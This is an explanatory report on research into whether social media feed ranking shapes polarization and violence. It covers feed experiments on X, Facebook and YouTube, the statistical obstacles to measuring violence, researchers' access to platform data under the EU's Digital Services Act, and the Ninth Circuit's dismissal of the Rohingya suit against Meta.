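An experiment on a real platform usually needs the company's help, which companies rarely give, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran one without that help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Their 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feeds and reordered them within about three seconds.

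A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants saw. After three days with a normal feed, one treatment group had nearly all of the hostile posts moved far down the feed for a week. Another had extra hostile posts added from its own political side. Each treatment group had a control group whose feed stayed the same.

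Participants then rated their feelings toward people in the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more gave ratings 2.5 points colder than theirs. While scrolling, the first group reported 4 to 5 points less anger and sadness on a 100-point scale, and the second group reported 4 to 5 points more. These differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

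The researchers describe two degrees as about three years' worth of the long-term growth in American polarization. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by Science Media Centre España, considers that meaningful. But at that rate, polarization grows slowly, by well under one degree a year. The estimates are also imprecise, and the true effect of removing hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

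This is good evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. It does not show that X's algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would, because both control groups had X's usual ranking. Piccardi and colleagues think engagement-based ranking probably amplifies hostile posts, since political posts get more engagement than other posts, but they found that hostile political posts did not get more engagement than milder political ones.

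### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the two. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Beforehand, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the trial could test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

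For people who had used the chronological feed, turning on the algorithm shifted an index of their political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. It did not change their party loyalties or affective polarization. The effects seemed to come mostly from Republicans and independents.

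Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on people's opinions. If it had reversed the effect of switching the algorithm on, the index would have moved by −0.12 SD, but it moved by +0.02 SD. A small sample doesn't explain this result, since this part of the trial had three times as many people as the part that switched the algorithm on.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and cut posts by news organizations from 27% of the feed to 11%. Some people who saw the activists' posts began following them, and turning the algorithm off does not undo those follows. Even these people's chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

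Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from people who accept the default, for instance in how much they care about controlling what they read. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other known traits, but they could not adjust for personality. Many people in the chronological group had also probably used the algorithmic feed at some point, because it was the default. If its effects last, some of these people should already have been affected before the trial, unless the algorithm had changed since. The explanation based on followed accounts is still better supported, because the researchers observed the change in whom people followed.

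### A copy of YouTube with slanted recommendations

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants saw an opening video, then chose each later one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video for a randomly chosen half of participants, and three did for the other half. The typical session lasted 23 minutes.

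The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than conservatives who received balanced recommendations. In one of the three studies that used this design, conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and some moderates 0.05 more conservative. Most other effects on opinion were too small to distinguish from zero, although the studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04.

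A fourth study tested the "rabbit hole" directly by assigning people a series of increasingly extreme videos about the minimum wage. Across the four studies, which included 8,883 people, the researchers found no substantial effect of the kind that popular accounts of YouTube predict.

Giving moderates a liberal or conservative opening video did shift their opinions, so the site could produce measurable effects. The results are good evidence against the idea that recommendations quickly radicalize ordinary viewers. They can't rule out effects that build up over years or occur only in a few vulnerable people. The researchers also avoided white nationalist videos for ethical reasons, and the minimum-wage videos they used instead are a mild substitute.

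### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Length of treatment | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, 2020 | About 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | No significant effect on polarization |
| No reshares on Facebook, 2020 | About 23,000 | 3 months | No significant effect on polarization or support for political violence |
| Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook, 2020 | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected; effects above 0.12 SD ruled out |
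| Deactivation, 2020 | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks, against 1 week for controls | No significant effect on polarization |
| Fewer or more hostile posts on X, 2024 | 1,256 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party |
| X's algorithm switched on, 2023 | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative; no effect on affective polarization |
| X's algorithm switched off, 2023 | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
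| Slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site, 2021–2022 | About 7,500 | 23 minutes on average | Mostly none; two shifts of 0.03 to 0.05 on a 0–1 scale |

How directly each trial changed the posts that might matter explains the pattern better than how long the trial ran, since one week on X had an effect and three months on Facebook had none. Piccardi and colleagues moved only hostile posts. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and on Facebook it brought more untrustworthy content but less incivility. If more untrustworthy content makes people more polarized and less incivility makes them less so, the two effects could cancel out.

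The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020. On X they made up about half of the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, and about a third of those in the re-ranking trial, which had excluded people who saw almost no politics. Moving political posts up or down therefore changes much more of an X user's feed. The years matter too, because opinions may be harder to shift in the last weeks of a presidential race than in a quiet summer, and because X in 2023 had a new owner who was changing the platform.

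Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the outcomes measured. Turning on X's algorithmic feed changed users' opinions about current events but not their feelings toward the other party, whereas re-ranking hostile posts changed those feelings. The 2020 experiments might have found an effect if they had measured opinions on newer controversies, although the eight attitudes in the like-minded trial did include beliefs about election misconduct.

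The two halves of the X trial matter most for judging past harm, because they suggest that the effect of switching an algorithm off does not show what effect it had when it was first switched on. A trial that gave people in Myanmar a chronological feed in August 2017 might have shown no effect on their attitudes, even if ranking had led them to nationalist pages over the previous three years. Nyhan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own result, since seeing fewer like-minded posts may not reduce polarization as much as seeing more would increase it.

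### Why the trials are too small to measure violence

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 people commit political violence in a year with one feed and 2 in 100,000 with another. The second feed doubles the risk, which would be a catastrophic effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many people:

*people in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1 + p0) / (p1 − p0)²*

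Here p0 and p1 are the two rates of violence. The 1.96 is how many standard errors a difference must reach to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed for a real effect to reach that threshold 80% of the time. The formula gives about 2.35 million people in each group, of whom about 24 in one group and 47 in the other would commit violence. With fewer cases, chance could too easily produce a similar gap between the groups.

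At these rates, the trial of like-minded sources, with 23,377 people, would most likely have included no violent participants. Recruiting enough volunteers would not be feasible. The deactivation study invited 10.6 million Facebook users to recruit 19,857. At that rate, a trial with 4.7 million people would take about 2.5 billion invitations, more than ten times the number of Americans who use Facebook.

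A company can experiment on millions of users without recruiting them. In 2010, researchers randomized messages encouraging people to vote among 61 million Facebook users, according to *Social influence and political mobilization*. They checked official records to see who had voted, but matched only 6 million people. Participation in a riot would be harder to measure because few countries have comparable records of it, and a company that linked its users to police files would create new dangers.

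Detecting smaller effects takes even larger trials. In the invented country with ten million adults, the deployed feed raised the rate of violence from 80 to 100 per million. Detecting that increase would take 3.5 million people in each group, and the two groups together would include most of the adult population. With interference between users, a trial that switched half of them would find rates of 92 and 88 per million, and detecting that difference would take 88 million people in each group.

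### What attitudes can stand in for

Because violence is rare, researchers measure something more common that might lead to it, such as attitudes toward an opposing group. These attitudes are a reasonable test of whether posts change beliefs, which is one step in the causal chain, but a poor test of whether posts help attackers organize or frighten moderates into silence, since neither requires a change of belief.

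Even where feeds cause violence by changing attitudes, a small average change is hard to interpret. Suppose hostility follows a bell curve and only the most hostile 1 in 100,000 people turn violent. If a feed made everyone more hostile by 0.03 SD, about the size of the statistically insignificant estimate for using Facebook in 2020, the number of people beyond that threshold would rise by about 14%. A shift of 0.1 SD would raise it by more than half, and that shift is smaller than the effects Nyhan and colleagues said they could confidently rule out.

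This is only a model, and real hostility may not behave this way. A feed could make millions of mild partisans a little colder without affecting anyone near the threshold, or it could affect only extremists and leave the average unchanged. A null result for attitudes therefore makes a large effect on violence less likely but doesn't rule it out, and a two-degree change on a feeling thermometer can't be converted into a number of attacks.

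Some outcomes are closer to violence and still common enough to measure. Researchers could ask people whether they would join a boycott, shelter a threatened neighbor or report a planned attack, and could record whether they share a call to gather. These measures would be more informative if someone first showed that they predicted who took part in violence in places where it occurred.

### Randomizing whole communities

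Comparing individuals who were assigned different feeds also misses effects that spread between people. The voting messages directly persuaded about 60,000 people to vote, and another 280,000 voted because their close friends had received a message. The researchers detected this indirect effect by also comparing the friends of people who received a message with the friends of people who did not. Without that comparison, they would have missed more than four-fifths of the total effect.

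A person's decision to commit violence probably depends on other people even more than a decision to vote does. The obvious remedy is to randomize whole districts. In the invented country, the trial would then compare rates of 100 and 80 perpetrators per million, instead of 92 and 88.

The price is a larger sample. Because violence clusters within districts, statisticians multiply the required number of people by:

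*1 + (people per district − 1) × correlation between people in the same district*

With 50,000 adults per district and a correlation of 0.0001, the multiplier is 6. Even that small a correlation means here that districts' rates of violence typically differ from the national average by about as much as the average itself. The trial would need about 21 million people in each group. This is far fewer than the 88 million needed when neighbors have different feeds, because the effect to be detected is five times larger, but it is still more than the country has. Researchers could reduce the number by pairing districts with similar histories of violence, or combine several countries.

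A more elaborate design would also show how the harm spreads. In some districts everyone would get the deployed feed, in some nobody would, and in the rest a random half of users would. Comparing users within the half-and-half districts would isolate the effect of a person's own feed, and comparing the districts where everyone got the feed with those where nobody did would show the total effect.

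Instead of districts, a company could use groups of users who are friends or who belong to the same Facebook groups as its units. This keeps most online influence inside each unit and is a good way to study how rumors spread. It is worse for studying riots, because people on the same street could be in different units but face the same crowd.

The ethical problems grow when an experiment changes feeds for larger groups of people. People can decline to join a trial of individual feeds, but if a trial changes the feeds of a whole district, everyone living there is exposed to the risk, including people without accounts. Nobody could defend deliberately giving a district a feed that researchers expect to cause killings. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it partly for ethical reasons, and planned to stop the trial early if it affected participants' welfare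 much more than expected. Such a rule works well for anxiety, which researchers can measure every few weeks, but if the harm is a massacre, the rule would stop the trial only after people had been killed.

The most defensible trial would test a feed that researchers expect to be safer. But if they are confident that it is safer, they should not withhold it from half the districts in a country close to mass violence. Choosing districts by lottery is easier to justify when the company can't introduce the safer feed everywhere at once, for example because it has too few moderators who know the local languages. It is at least as fair as starting with the most profitable districts. Companies already change feeds for whole countries without asking anyone's consent. An ordinary launch exposes people to the same risks as a trial, and researchers learn much less from it.

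## Who holds the data and who can see it

Platforms record much of what researchers have tried to reconstruct with bots, volunteers' browsers and interviews. Facebook, for example, needs a record of what a user has already seen, and how they reacted, to rank their next batch of posts. The companies therefore hold the best evidence on most claims about their systems, unless they have deleted it. Outsiders have obtained parts of it through leaks, lawsuits, projects the companies approved and, since 2023, a European law.

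### The records an attribution needs

| Record | What it contains | What is untestable without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure logs | Which posts each account saw, when, and whether they came through the feed, a recommendation, a search or a message | Whether attackers, or people who influenced them, saw the posts because of ranking |
| Ranking scores and model versions | The posts available at each login, their scores, and the software that produced the scores | How far the ranking rule amplified a post compared with another rule |
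| Internal experiments | What happened when some users got a different feed | Whether the company's own ranking changes affected what users believed, wrote or did |
| Moderation decisions | Users' reports, the time of each review, and any removal or demotion | How many fewer people would have seen a post under better moderation |
| Deleted content | The posts, and details of who ran the accounts | What the worst posts said, and whether the perpetrators wrote them |

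The invented rumor about the shopkeeper reached 40,000 people by midnight. To estimate its audience in a chronological feed, an analyst would list every login that evening, put the available posts in date order, and count the people who would have scrolled far enough to see the rumor. Suppose that count is 15,000. If 5,000 of them saw it only because a friend shared it, and those friends would have missed it in a chronological feed, the estimate falls to 10,000.

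This calculation needs records of individual logins and shares, not just a total view count. If the baseline is last year's ranking rule instead of a chronological feed, the analyst also needs a working copy of last year's models. The analyst must still assume that people would have logged in as often and scrolled as far with a different feed.

The last step, from posts to violence, requires records that platforms don't usually have. A company knows which accounts saw a rumor, while police and courts may know who joined the mob. Somebody has to match the two sets of records to establish whether the people in the mob had seen the rumor.

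### The Facebook Papers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on political misinformation at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to US regulators, Congress and journalists. The documents are mostly presentations, memos and staff discussions, so they are a good guide to what employees knew but cannot replace logs.

One of the best-known figures is that 64% of joins to extremist groups came through Facebook's recommendation tools. If none of those joins would have happened without the tools, the tools multiplied joins by about 2.8. As with the Wirathu video, the figure doesn't show that the tools favored extremist groups, because the tools may have accounted for just as large a share of joins to gardening groups.

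Facebook's researchers also ran tests much like the sock-puppet audits of YouTube. In 2019 one of them created an account for "Carol Smith," a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina. NBC News reported that within two days Facebook was recommending QAnon groups, though the account had shown no interest in the conspiracy theory. That February another researcher opened an account as a user in India and followed every recommendation. According to The New York Times, the feed soon filled with hate speech, misinformation and celebrations of violence. But a suicide bomber killed about 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir during the test, so a chronological feed might have filled with angry posts too. Neither test had a comparison account with a different ranking rule.

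The papers also show that in 2019 Facebook's researchers reported that political parties in Europe thought the 2018 ranking formula, which gave so much weight to reshares and comments, rewarded attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative, according to The Wall Street Journal. This is evidence that ranking affects what people write, an effect that experiments on individual readers mostly miss. But the estimate came from the party, which had a reason to blame the formula for its tone. Someone could check it by counting the party's negative posts before and after the change, on Facebook and elsewhere.

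Some of the documents change what can be concluded from published figures. Facebook reported that its software had found about 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user complained. An internal estimate was that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both can be true, but only the second indicates how much hate speech stayed up. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and the company removes 40, of which its software found 39, the first figure is 97.5% and the second is 4%.

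### A study that Meta stopped

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of the effects of deactivating Facebook. US school districts suing Meta and other platforms later obtained documents about the study. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who left for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta ended the research because it had found causal evidence of harm.

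Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different reason for stopping the study. According to Legal Reader, he said it was a pilot meant to overcome "expectation effects" and had failed to do so. People know when they have left Facebook, so those who have read that it makes people miserable may report feeling better only because they expect to. Fast Company reports that some employees disagreed that media coverage had influenced the findings.

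Stone's objection is reasonable, but it applies to every deactivation trial, including those that Meta helped academics publish. Those trials also found that people felt slightly better after leaving, so Mercury's result is not surprising. Mercury matters here mainly because it shows that a company can decide which of its studies the public sees. Its result has no direct bearing on violence or ranking. If Meta wrote down in advance what result would end the pilot, that document would help show whether Meta stopped it because of the method or the findings.

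Leaks are selective too. Suppose a company tests 200 changes to its feed, none of which affects users' hostility. At the usual 5% significance level, about ten will appear to have an effect by chance, half for the worse and half for the better. A whistleblower might copy the alarming reports while the company publishes the reassuring ones. Either set would mislead readers, even though every document in it was genuine.

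Haugen was looking for evidence of harm, and much of what she copied came from colleagues whose job was to find problems. Their findings deserve some extra weight because the results embarrassed their employer, although people who want more resources for safety work also have a reason to exaggerate problems. A complete list of experiments, including those that found nothing, would largely correct for this bias. Researchers have asked for data on companies' internal tests under Europe's access rules, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

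### The Gambia's request for deleted accounts

Facebook began removing the Myanmar military's accounts and pages in August 2018, but it kept copies. In June 2020 The Gambia asked a US federal court to order the company to provide evidence for The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar. US law allows courts to order such disclosure for use in foreign and international tribunals. The Gambia wanted officials' posts and messages, documents from the internal investigation in which Facebook found the covert accounts, and testimony from the company.

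Facebook objected that the request was too burdensome and that the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, prohibited it from releasing the content. On September 22, 2021, in *Republic of the Gambia v. Facebook, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021), magistrate judge Zia Faruqui ordered Facebook to produce the deleted content and the documents from its investigation, but refused to require testimony. He wrote that locking the content away would mean "throwing away the opportunity to understand how disinformation begat genocide of the Rohingya," as quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

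Facebook asked a more senior judge, James Boasberg, to review the order. By then it had agreed to provide public posts and their metadata, so only private pages and messages were still in dispute. The statute protects copies that a provider keeps "for purposes of backup protection," and The Gambia argued that a copy cannot be a backup once the original is gone. In a December ruling, *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc*, Boasberg (2021) rejected that argument. He reasoned that if deletion ended the protection, a company could close a user's account and then give that user's private messages to anyone, including the government. He overturned the part of the order that covered private communications.

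The judge refused to reconsider in March 2022, the legal news service Mealey's (2022) reported. The Gambia and Meta reached a partial agreement about posts and investigation documents by January 2023, according to *Gambia, Meta Settle 2 Discovery Requests Over Genocide Posts, Documents* (Mealey's, 2023). *Gambia, Meta Settle Remaining Discovery Disputes Over Myanmar’s Acts Of Genocide* (Mealey's, 2023) reports that they settled their remaining disputes that August, more than three years after The Gambia first asked.

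Boasberg noted that Facebook had meanwhile given about 1.5 million pages, in 13 batches, to the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar. The setback in Washington did not keep Facebook evidence out of the genocide case, because the IIMM shared its analysis with both sides.

Even if The Gambia had won everything it asked for in the US court, it would probably have learned little about ranking. It wanted evidence of what Myanmar's officials intended and how they coordinated, not of whether a chronological feed would have shown their posts to fewer people. Boasberg's ruling on private communications did not decide whether Facebook could release its own records of who saw what.

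### Independent by permission

The experiments around the 2020 US election gave outside academics unusually good access to Facebook's data, but only because Meta agreed to it. The academics registered their plans in advance, took no money from the company and had the final say over what went into the papers, but only Meta's employees could handle users' raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous, but wrote in *Science* in 2023 that it was independent only by Meta's permission and should not be a model for future work.

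Outsiders can only ask for data they know about. Readers also cannot check what a paper leaves out, as the later dispute over Facebook's emergency measures showed. Companies also determine which places researchers study by granting or refusing permission. A company can approve an experiment on polarization in the United States and refuse one on ethnic violence in Myanmar, and outsiders may never learn of the refusal.

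### Public posts

Researchers have also lost some of their access to public posts. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). CrowdTangle had shown how public Facebook and Instagram posts were spreading.

Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Content Library, a searchable archive of public posts for approved researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions. It includes view counts, which would have helped the UN investigators, who had only reactions and shares. But view counts do not show who saw a post or whether ranking led them to it. The archive also leaves out deleted posts, which include much of the most important material in the Myanmar case.

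Researchers can instead scrape public pages, which means copying them with software. X's terms prohibited this, and the company has sued researchers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that about €40 million of that was for obstructing researchers.

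Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data since 2023. X approved nobody in the first five months, and its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%. Three employees assessed applications part-time, and X steered rejected applicants toward a service costing at least $5,000 a month. The Commission decided that X could not charge such fees, refuse people for living outside the EU, or ban qualified researchers from scraping.

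Other companies seem more willing to share data, at least on paper. Bruns writes that, according to researchers who report their results to an independent tracker, TikTok approved about three-quarters of applications for data, while X rejected about three-quarters. But approval doesn't guarantee good data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found both TikTok and Meta in breach of their duty to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, European Commission, 2025). On November 30, 2026, it accepted binding commitments from Meta in the same case. The announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (European Commission), covers tools for reporting illegal posts and appealing moderation decisions, but not researchers' access.

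### Europe's right to internal data

Even a complete set of public posts leaves out exposure logs, ranking scores and experiments. Another part of Article 40 allows "vetted researchers" to request data that is not public. The Commission adopted the rules for these requests in July 2025, and they took effect that October. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from Croatia's regulator, HAKOM, the rules require companies to document the data they hand over, including logs of changes to it. Researchers need this documentation because a jump in recorded views might reflect a new way of counting them.

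A researcher applies to a national regulator, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which covered 15 of the 25 designated services when it published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025). If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal demand called a reasoned request. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. Companies are especially likely to ask for changes when the request is for ranking models.

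National regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by May 19, 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official said at the time that nobody had obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Weller said in mid-September that regulators had still approved none of the applications. The law firm Matheson expected the Irish regulator to issue its first reasoned request soon (*Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*).

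Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi wanted to study whether paid influencers and livestreams on TikTok had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team applied for data, including reported posts and internal moderation guidelines, on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator refused the application in February 2026, finding fault on five of seven counts (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don’t succeed*).

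Goanta and Iamnitchi had failed to prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They also had not adequately justified the data and time frames they wanted, or shown that they could keep the data secure. They accept much of the blame, and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers from the start. They also warn that the most sensitive findings may be hard to publish or hard for anyone else to check.

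Another difficulty is that applicants have to describe data they have never seen. The law requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called these superficial so far. An applicant who does not know that a company stores how each viewer reached a video is unlikely to ask for that data.

Regulators can obtain more data than researchers. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had been seen billions of times in the EU. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists Meta's replies to information requests among the evidence. To establish a breach, the Commission needs to show only that Meta handled a risk badly. Attributing harm would also require showing how much money users lost as a result.

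The annual risk reports that the law requires are less useful for attribution. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that the reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. For example, TikTok reported labeling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether that was all the AI-generated videos on the platform or only some.

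### Could researchers use these rules to study Myanmar?

Article 40 does not limit requests to recent events, but it is of little use if the company no longer has the records. A platform that has deleted its 2017 exposure logs cannot recreate them in 2026. Models are also hard to recover, because a company may have kept the code but not the data and settings needed to run it.

Geography is a bigger obstacle, because research under Article 40 has to contribute to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public security or fundamental rights. In its decision against X, the Commission accepted that a project may collect data from outside the EU if this helps to explain a risk within it. A study of how ranking spreads ethnic hatred in several countries might therefore include Myanmar as a comparison, although that decision was about public data. A study only of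 what Facebook did in Myanmar would probably not qualify, wherever the researchers lived.

Countries outside the EU can pass their own data access laws, but even rich ones have been slow to do so. In September 2026, a UK taskforce concluded that researchers there still faced significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Myanmar's military rulers are unlikely to let independent researchers investigate the army's propaganda, and a law giving the government access to users' data would be dangerous.

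The IIMM is probably better placed than any academic to investigate the 2017 attacks. It already has a large collection of material from Facebook, and it builds cases against individual perpetrators. If Meta still has exposure logs from that year, the IIMM could ask what known attackers saw in the weeks before the violence and how it reached them. Meta could help by disclosing whether those logs still exist, which would not require releasing anyone's private messages.

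## How courts have dealt with causation

Courts can order a company to hand over its records and question its engineers under oath, so a trial would be a good way to find out whether a platform helped cause mass violence. No such trial has taken place over Myanmar or Ethiopia, and the International Court of Justice judged Myanmar's conduct rather than Meta's. The lawsuits that have reached a verdict concern harm to the mental health of young Americans, which is far more common than mass violence and involves fewer steps between the software and the injury.

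### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues over an injury usually has to prove general causation, meaning that the defendant's product or conduct can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this claimant's harm. The link must also be close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. In the invented city, the shopkeeper would need evidence that ranking can help bring mobs together and that it helped bring this mob to this shop. The shopkeeper would also have to persuade the court that the crowd's decision to burn the shop does not relieve the company of responsibility.

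The first two points normally require experts, and a judge decides which experts a jury may hear. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert to have enough data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether a method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and how widely scientists accept it.

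Judges can also exclude an expert whose conclusion goes too far beyond the data. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals he had handled at work. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that developed cancer after being injected with PCBs. The trial judge excluded the testimony and the Supreme Court upheld that decision, noting that the mice had received far larger doses than the electrician had and developed a different cancer.

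An expert for the Rohingya would face a similar objection. The best natural experiments on social media and violence come from Germany and the United States, and they measure the effect of access to a platform. The expert would need further evidence to show that a ranking rule can increase violence, and more evidence again to show that Facebook's rule did so in Rakhine State in 2017.

To prove specific causation, experts often list the possible causes of an illness and rule them out one at a time, a method called differential etiology. This method works poorly for mass violence because the causes can work together. Evidence that the army wanted to expel the Rohingya does not rule out a contribution from Facebook, and even if Facebook spread hatred, the army might have attacked without it. Some courts also accept a study showing that an exposure doubled the risk, but nobody has produced such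 a study for social media feeds and ethnic violence.

Most lawsuits over mass violence end before the court weighs evidence of causation. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case at the start. The judge then assumes that the plausible allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

### The Rohingya plaintiffs' theory

The Rohingya suit in California ended at that stage. Two women, suing on behalf of a larger group of victims, asked for at least $150 billion. They argued that Facebook had helped spread hate speech that was "a substantial cause" of the genocide, according to the Lemkin Institute's *US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta*.

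The plaintiffs' theory begins with an algorithm that Facebook introduced in 2009. The Ninth Circuit illustrated the theory with the fish curry recipe and the conspiracy story. The plaintiffs alleged that the algorithm exploited instincts that all humans share, and that it did more damage in Myanmar because people there had less experience of the internet. They did not allege that it favored hatred of the Rohingya in particular. At trial, Meta could have replied that many other countries with inexperienced internet users had no genocide.

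The complaint said Facebook's design was defective in three ways: it rewarded extreme posts with likes and comments, amplified them, and gave users no way to report them in Burmese. The first two claims concern ranking and related features, and the third concerns moderation.

### Why the case was dismissed

On April 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal under Section 230. The law applies if the defendant provides an online service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher, and somebody else supplied the material. Both sides agreed that the first condition was met.

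On the second issue, the plaintiffs argued that they were suing over a badly designed product. The judges distinguished *Lemmon v. Snap*, in which the court had allowed a claim that a Snapchat filter encouraged users to speed, because that danger did not depend on what anyone posted. The harm to the Rohingya came through the content of other people's posts, and under the court's earlier decisions, recommending such posts counts as publishing them.

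The third condition depended on whether Meta had made a "material contribution" to the posts. The judges decided it had not, because Facebook gave users empty text boxes and did not tell them what to write, and because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that it treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from others.

"Material contribution" here means contributing to what makes a post unlawful, not to the violence that follows it. Suppose an algorithm shows a call to murder to ten times as many readers as a chronological feed would have, and one of the extra readers commits the murder. The algorithm would be a but-for cause of the death, but it would not have materially contributed to the post in the legal sense, because the author wrote every word.

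The facts in the ruling are only allegations. No expert testified about what Facebook's ranking had done, and no jury heard Meta's answer, so the ruling is not evidence for or against Facebook's role in the violence.

The plaintiffs also argued that the law of Myanmar should apply because it has no equivalent of Section 230. The judges replied that their legal expert had found no case in Myanmar about a social media company, and that no statute there dealt with such companies as publishers.

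The claim about reporting tools failed for a different reason. The plaintiffs mentioned it once in their opening brief and not at all in their reply, so the judges treated it as abandoned. It might have survived if they had argued it more fully. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc.* (2026), decided that November, the Ninth Circuit let a woman suing over sex trafficking pursue a claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report it. The court followed a 2025 precedent and reasoned that Meta could improve its reporting tools without having to monitor what users post.

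The Rohingya plaintiffs thus lost the claim best supported by the evidence from Myanmar, that Facebook moderated badly. Even with that claim, they would have had to show that a Burmese reporting tool would have prevented some of the violence, which nobody has shown.

### The concurrences and the request for a rehearing

All three judges said in two concurrences that their court had been reading Section 230 too broadly. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit its protection to traditional publishing decisions, such as whether to print, withdraw or alter something. She said a company that recommends posts is more like a marketer, matchmaker or recruiter. If precedent had not bound her, she would have held that Section 230 did not bar the Rohingya plaintiffs' claims.

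Berzon relied partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described a platform's choices about how to order posts as the platform's own expression. Another appeals court used the same reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok had recommended videos of a "Blackout Challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it, and the court held that Section 230 did not bar her mother's suit. The causal chain in that case is short because TikTok's own software selected the videos for the girl who copied them.

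Judge Ryan Nelson, who also wrote the main opinion, agreed that recommendation algorithms should often fall outside Section 230, but thought this was the wrong case for changing the rule. He described the 2009 algorithm as primitive and not tailored to individual users. Berzon answered that the complaint also alleged recommendations based on users' interests. Their disagreement shows how little the court knew about the software. A trial would have had to establish what Facebook was running in Myanmar in 2017, eight years after the version described in the ruling.

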